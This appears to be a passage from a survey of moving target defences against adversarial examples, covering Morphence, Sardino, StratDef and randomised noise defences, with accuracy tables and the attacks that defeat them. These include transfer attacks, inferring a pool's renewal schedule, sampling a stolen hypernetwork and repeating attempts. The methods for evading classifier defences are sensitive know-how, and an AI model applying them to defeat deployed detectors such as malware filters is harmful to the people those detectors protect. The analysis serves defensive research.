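Unlike random selection, the fourth step always gives the same input the same answer until the pool expires, so the attacker faces a fixed ensemble. The defender also runs every model on every input. The attacker may need to fool only one model, if that model is more confident in the wrong label than the others are in the right one. Amich and Eshete chose to use the most confident model's answer because they expected the ordinary models to be more confident on unaltered images and the adversarially trained ones to be more confident on altered images.

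The query budget Q must be large enough that the next pool is ready before the budget runs out. If a server under continuous traffic answers a query every 10 milliseconds and a new pool takes an hour to make, the server will answer 360,000 queries in that time. A stock of spare pools delays the problem, but in the long run each pool must serve about that many queries unless the defender makes several pools at once. Amich and Eshete used a budget of 1,000 queries in their tests, with five pools of ten models prepared beforehand.

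### Sorting inputs before choosing a model

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a detector for out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). The detector learns features from the training images, groups the images into clusters, and measures how far a new input lies from those clusters. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns the prediction of the most confident of the p adversarially trained models. Otherwise, it returns the prediction of the most confident of the remaining models.

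The defender sets the threshold at a percentile of the distances for ordinary images. At the 95th percentile, about one ordinary image in 20 goes to the adversarially trained models, which are less accurate on such images. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile catches more attacks but sends about one ordinary image in ten to those models.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the answers to many slightly different queries. Five of the ten digit models and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models had adversarial training.

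| Dataset and attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Digits, FGSM | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Digits, PGD | 0.3 | 4.1 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Digits, SPSA | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
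| CIFAR-10, none | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 28.2 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 75.1 |

Both papers call FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner white-box attacks, but the attacker had access only to the base model, not the pool. The results for the two Morphence systems therefore measure how well examples built on the base model transfer to its retrained copies. This would explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack sharply reduced the accuracy of both fixed networks but had little effect on Morphence on digits, since the minimal perturbations it finds transfer poorly. A pool of four models without adversarial training kept about 91% accuracy on digits under that attack, but only about 18% under FGSM. The fixed networks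 appear to have faced attacks built directly on them, which makes the comparison too favourable to the pools.

The perturbation budget was also 0.3 for both datasets. This is about ten times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 rows are not comparable with results at that budget.

On CIFAR-10, Morphence did no better than the undefended network against PGD. Both scored about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Amich and colleagues found that the confidence rule had sent almost all the PGD examples to models without adversarial training, which were the least able to resist the attack. With the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile, 44% of the PGD examples went to adversarially trained models, and at the 90th percentile all of them did.

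The detector creates another weak point. When nine of the ten models have adversarial training, every input that looks ordinary goes to the tenth. An attacker who kept a perturbed image below the detector's threshold would face only that one undefended network. Amich and colleagues did not report testing such an attack, but Carlini and Wagner defeated ten earlier detectors, which suggests that it could work.

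Hiding the base model would not have helped much against FGSM. Amich and Eshete also tested an attacker without the base model, who trained a substitute on Morphence's answers. FGSM on the substitute reduced accuracy to 74.1% on digits and 40.8% on CIFAR-10, only two or three points higher than when the attacker had the base model.

### Do old adversarial examples fail against a new pool?

Amich and Eshete tested whether adversarial examples expire when the pool is replaced. They ran SPSA against the first pool and submitted the same examples to the next four. On digits, an average of 87% of the examples that had fooled the first pool failed against a later one. On CIFAR-10, only 21% failed, even though the defender had replaced every model.

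The new models started as copies of the same model and were trained on versions of the same photographs. Giving each copy its own transformed training set reduced transfer within a CIFAR-10 pool from 95% to 86% for FGSM and from 84% to 78% for SPSA. Replacing models frequently helps little if the replacements share that many weaknesses.

An attacker may not need adversarial examples that still work after the pool is replaced. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested Morphence, DeepMTD, MTDeep and StratDef, a later scheme that chooses among models of several kinds. They attacked detectors for Android and Windows malware by adding program features, or removing them where possible, within rules meant to keep the malware working. Their attackers saw only labels and did not know that the defence changed over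 time. Most of the defences failed in fewer than 100 queries on average on the Android datasets and fewer than 150 on the Windows dataset, out of a budget of 1,000.

Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can estimate the budget. They sent Morphence the same file thousands of times and watched for changes in the label. The label differed from the 3,000th query to the 5,000th and again from the 7,000th to the 8,000th, which suggested that the pool changed every 1,000 queries or less. An attacker who knows this can finish the search before the pool changes. Rashid and Such recommend replacing models based on time or at random, so that users cannot influence the schedule.

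Two of the other schemes hardly varied their answers. DeepMTD makes new models only when the device is idle, and MTDeep's optimiser gave all the probability to one model. If an example fooled either scheme once, it fooled that scheme on all 100 repeats. Against StratDef, which varied its choice, examples from the transfer attack worked on 95% of repeats for one Android dataset, 65% for the other and 53% for the Windows dataset.

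Keeping the training data secret often gave no extra protection against transfer attacks, because attackers without it did at least as well by training substitute models on the defence's answers. Rashid and Such suggest that the substitutes copied the target's behaviour more closely. These results are for malware, where each feature is either present or absent, so each change has a large effect. Attacks on images may need many more queries.

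### Sardino, a new ensemble for every frame

DeepMTD needed 45 minutes to make 20 models for traffic signs. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaced this retraining with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns 256 random numbers into all the weights of a small three-layer image classifier. On the same type of small computer, it generated 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds.

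Song and colleagues train the hypernetwork to minimise J₁ + J₂. The first term is the usual classification loss of the networks it generates. The second is

J₂ = exp(−Var(θ)),

where Var(θ) is the average variance of the generated weights, so training rewards networks with different weights. A second network learns at the same time to produce small perturbations that fool the generated classifiers, and the hypernetwork learns to generate classifiers that resist them. As with Zhou and colleagues' measure of weight spread, different weights do not guarantee different mistakes.

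Sardino makes a new ensemble for each video frame and runs all of its members rather than drawing one at random. A planner predicts the running time and chooses the largest ensemble, up to 100 networks, that should meet the frame's deadline. The system then applies the same kind of consistency check as DeepMTD and sends any image it flags to a person to label.

Among 100,000 generated classifiers, individual accuracy on unaltered German traffic signs ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained network. However, testing 100 networks on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, so a defender could not renew the ensemble for every frame and also check each one before using it.

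Song and colleagues first gave the training data to the attacker, who trained a surrogate network and built adversarial examples against it. With false alarms on about 2% of unaltered images, Sardino defeated 96.3% of FGSM examples, 97.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples, 91.5% of universal perturbations and 88.2% of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns stuck onto an object. These figures count every flagged image as a success, which assumes that the person labels it correctly.

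An attacker who obtained the ensemble in use did much better, evading the detector 52% of the time at a false positive rate of 1.1% and 37% of the time at 5.2%. Song and colleagues conclude that rapid renewal is essential. If the ensemble changes for every frame, an attacker who copies it from the device's memory has no time to use it. They exclude an attacker who can read every new ensemble as the device makes it because, they argue, he could take over the whole system.

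### Attacking the generator

The hypernetwork itself stays the same, so an attacker can steal it and generate as many networks as he likes. Let h(z) be the weights it produces from random numbers z. Against a single generated network, the attacker's best success rate is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of P_z[f(x + δ; h(z)) ≠ y].

This is S(x), the success rate for an ordinary pool, with the sum over M models replaced by a probability over all possible networks. Regenerating the networks hides the current draw, as random selection does, but does not change this maximum.

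The attacker cannot calculate the probability exactly, but he can estimate it. He generates a few thousand networks, searches for a perturbation that fools most of them, and tests it on 1,000 new ones. If it fools 90% of those, its true success rate is very likely within two percentage points of 90%. The hypernetwork's speed also helps him, because it can generate about 10,000 networks a second even on the defender's small computer.

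Running a large ensemble does not prevent this kind of attack. If a perturbation makes 95% of all generated networks return the same wrong label, about 95 networks in an ensemble of 100 will return it. Unless the defender requires almost complete agreement, the perturbed input will pass the consistency check nearly every time, even though the attacker has never seen that ensemble.

Song and colleagues tested an attacker who used the hypernetwork to generate a surrogate ensemble and built adversarial examples on that ensemble. Sardino defeated a much higher share of these than the 48% and 63% it defeated when the attacker had the ensemble in use. This is evidence that the generated networks differ. But a perturbation fitted to one ensemble may exploit peculiarities of its members. An attacker who kept generating new networks during the search would tend to find weaknesses that most of them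 share, and Song and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

Regeneration could still protect well if the generator produced networks that share few weaknesses, as in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' infinite pool. Sardino's networks all have the same architecture and come from one hypernetwork trained on one set of images. Song and colleagues suggest using several hypernetworks to generate different architectures.

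### Repeated attempts

Whether a defender draws from a fixed pool or generates new models, a fresh draw gives the attacker another chance. If an altered input succeeds with probability s on each independent draw, N attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − s)^N.

An adversarial input that works on one draw in three succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, and at least once in ten attempts with probability 98%.

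An attacker can retry against a randomised defence until an attempt succeeds. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The paper compares randomised smoothing with a version that always uses the same noise. The two have the same expected accuracy against a single attempt. Repeated attempts lowered the randomised version's accuracy but not the fixed version's, even when each answer combined predictions on 100 noisy copies of the input.

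The calculation requires the attack's success rate on a particular input, not its average over many inputs. Suppose an attack succeeds on a third of draws. If it always works on a third of images and never on the rest, five attempts per image still succeed only on that third. If it instead works on one draw in three for every image, at least one of five attempts succeeds on 87% of images. The published robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

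Repeated attempts also make a rarely used weak model more dangerous. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's version of boosted adversarial training, the defender used the fragile second network for about 10% of inputs. An attacker who aimed only at that network would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. With unlimited attempts, an attacker needs to fool only one model in the pool.

When an attacker needs only one success, as with a malware filter or a face-recognition lock, the defender can limit the damage by locking the account after a few failures. The defender could also derive the choice of model from a secret key and the image, so that resubmitting the same image always selects the same model. But the attacker could then get a new draw from the pool by changing one pixel slightly, which usually wouldn't spoil the attack.

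A car might classify a road sign by majority vote over five frames, with a classifier drawn independently for each frame. If the attack has a 1/3 chance of fooling each draw, always in favour of the same wrong label, it succeeds 21% of the time. If the chance is 2/3, it succeeds 79% of the time. Combining frames therefore helps the defender when the attack usually fails on a single frame and helps the attacker when it usually works. This calculation ignores changes in distance, angle and light between frames.

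### How random answers slow a search

An attacker has to find a useful perturbation before he can resubmit it. If he sees only outputs, he may start by estimating how a small change to the image affects the loss. He submits the image x and a slightly altered copy x + μu, where u is a direction and μ a small step, and compares the results. Under random selection, model i may answer one query and model j the other, so the difference is

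Lᵢ(x + μu) − Lⱼ(x) = [Lᵢ(x + μu) − Lᵢ(x)] + [Lᵢ(x) − Lⱼ(x)].

The attacker wants to measure the first bracket. The second is the difference between the two models on the original image, which stays the same however small the step is. An attacker who uses only labels has a similar problem, because an image near a boundary may get different labels on successive queries.

Studies of random noise support this reasoning, although they add noise to one model rather than choosing among several. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports that adding a small amount of noise to each input defeated most of the query-based attacks tested, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues,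 2023) adds the noise to the network's intermediate features instead, and reports protection both against attackers who see the model's scores and against those who see only its labels.

The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. The random error falls with the square root of the number of repeats. If he wants to measure a change of 0.01 and the models typically differ by about 0.1, he needs about 100 repeats to reduce the error to 0.01, and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.001. Needing so many queries can make an attack impractical on a service that charges for queries or limits them.

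The attacker can also take larger steps when probing. According to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is compared with those steps. A defender can increase added noise until ordinary accuracy suffers, but random selection provides only as much variation as there is between the models' scores. If the models give nearly the same scores near the image, the attacker can search almost as if there were only one model.

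Random answers therefore slow an attacker's search for a perturbation, but help him once he has one that works some of the time. Both stages involve sending many similar inputs, so Rashid and Such recommend combining moving target defences with a detector that monitors the sequence of queries. The defence could then switch models when an attack appears to be under way.
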